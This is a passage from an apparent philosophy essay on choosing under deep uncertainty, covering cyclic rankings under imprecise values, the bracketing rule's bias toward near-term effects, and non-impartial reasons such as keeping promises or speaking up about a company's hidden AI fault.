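Their version can still rank options in a circle. Suppose Ann gets 2 from option A, 1 from B and 0 from C, while Ben gets 0 from A, 5 from C, and anything from −10 to +10 from B. C ranks above A because its total is 5 and A's is 2. But B's effect on Ben is too uncertain to compare with the others, so any comparison with B depends only on what Ann gets, which puts A above B and B above C. Someone who followed these rankings one choice at a time could trade around the circle and end up with something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues give a rule for sequences of choices that prevents this, but they concede that it may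 fail to recommend gathering information even when that seems called for.

Bracketing also gives no answer when an action clearly helps one group and clearly harms another, and nobody can tell which effect is larger. When it does give an answer, it usually favours actions whose benefits come soon. A donor who brackets would judge AI control research mainly by whether it prevents harm over the next few years, and would ignore its effect on the far future, which is why most people support it. Ignoring that effect matches a common intuition about what we can be responsible for, but it may be far larger than the effects she counts. If an impartial altruist cares about everyone, not knowing how future people will fare is an odd reason to decide only by the effects on other people.

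The other possibility is to choose for reasons that are not impartial in this sense. A person can keep her promises, tell the truth, look after those who depend on her and refuse to take part in something she thinks wrong without estimating what the world will be like in 2326. These reasons fit well with maximality, because if the impartial comparison permits several options, she can follow her other reasons without choosing anything clearly worse for the world. An engineer who believes that her company is hiding a dangerous fault in its AI system has good reason to speak up, even if she can't work out the effect on the next three centuries. Such reasons are less helpful to a foundation choosing between two research programmes, neither of which breaks a promise or wrongs anyone.
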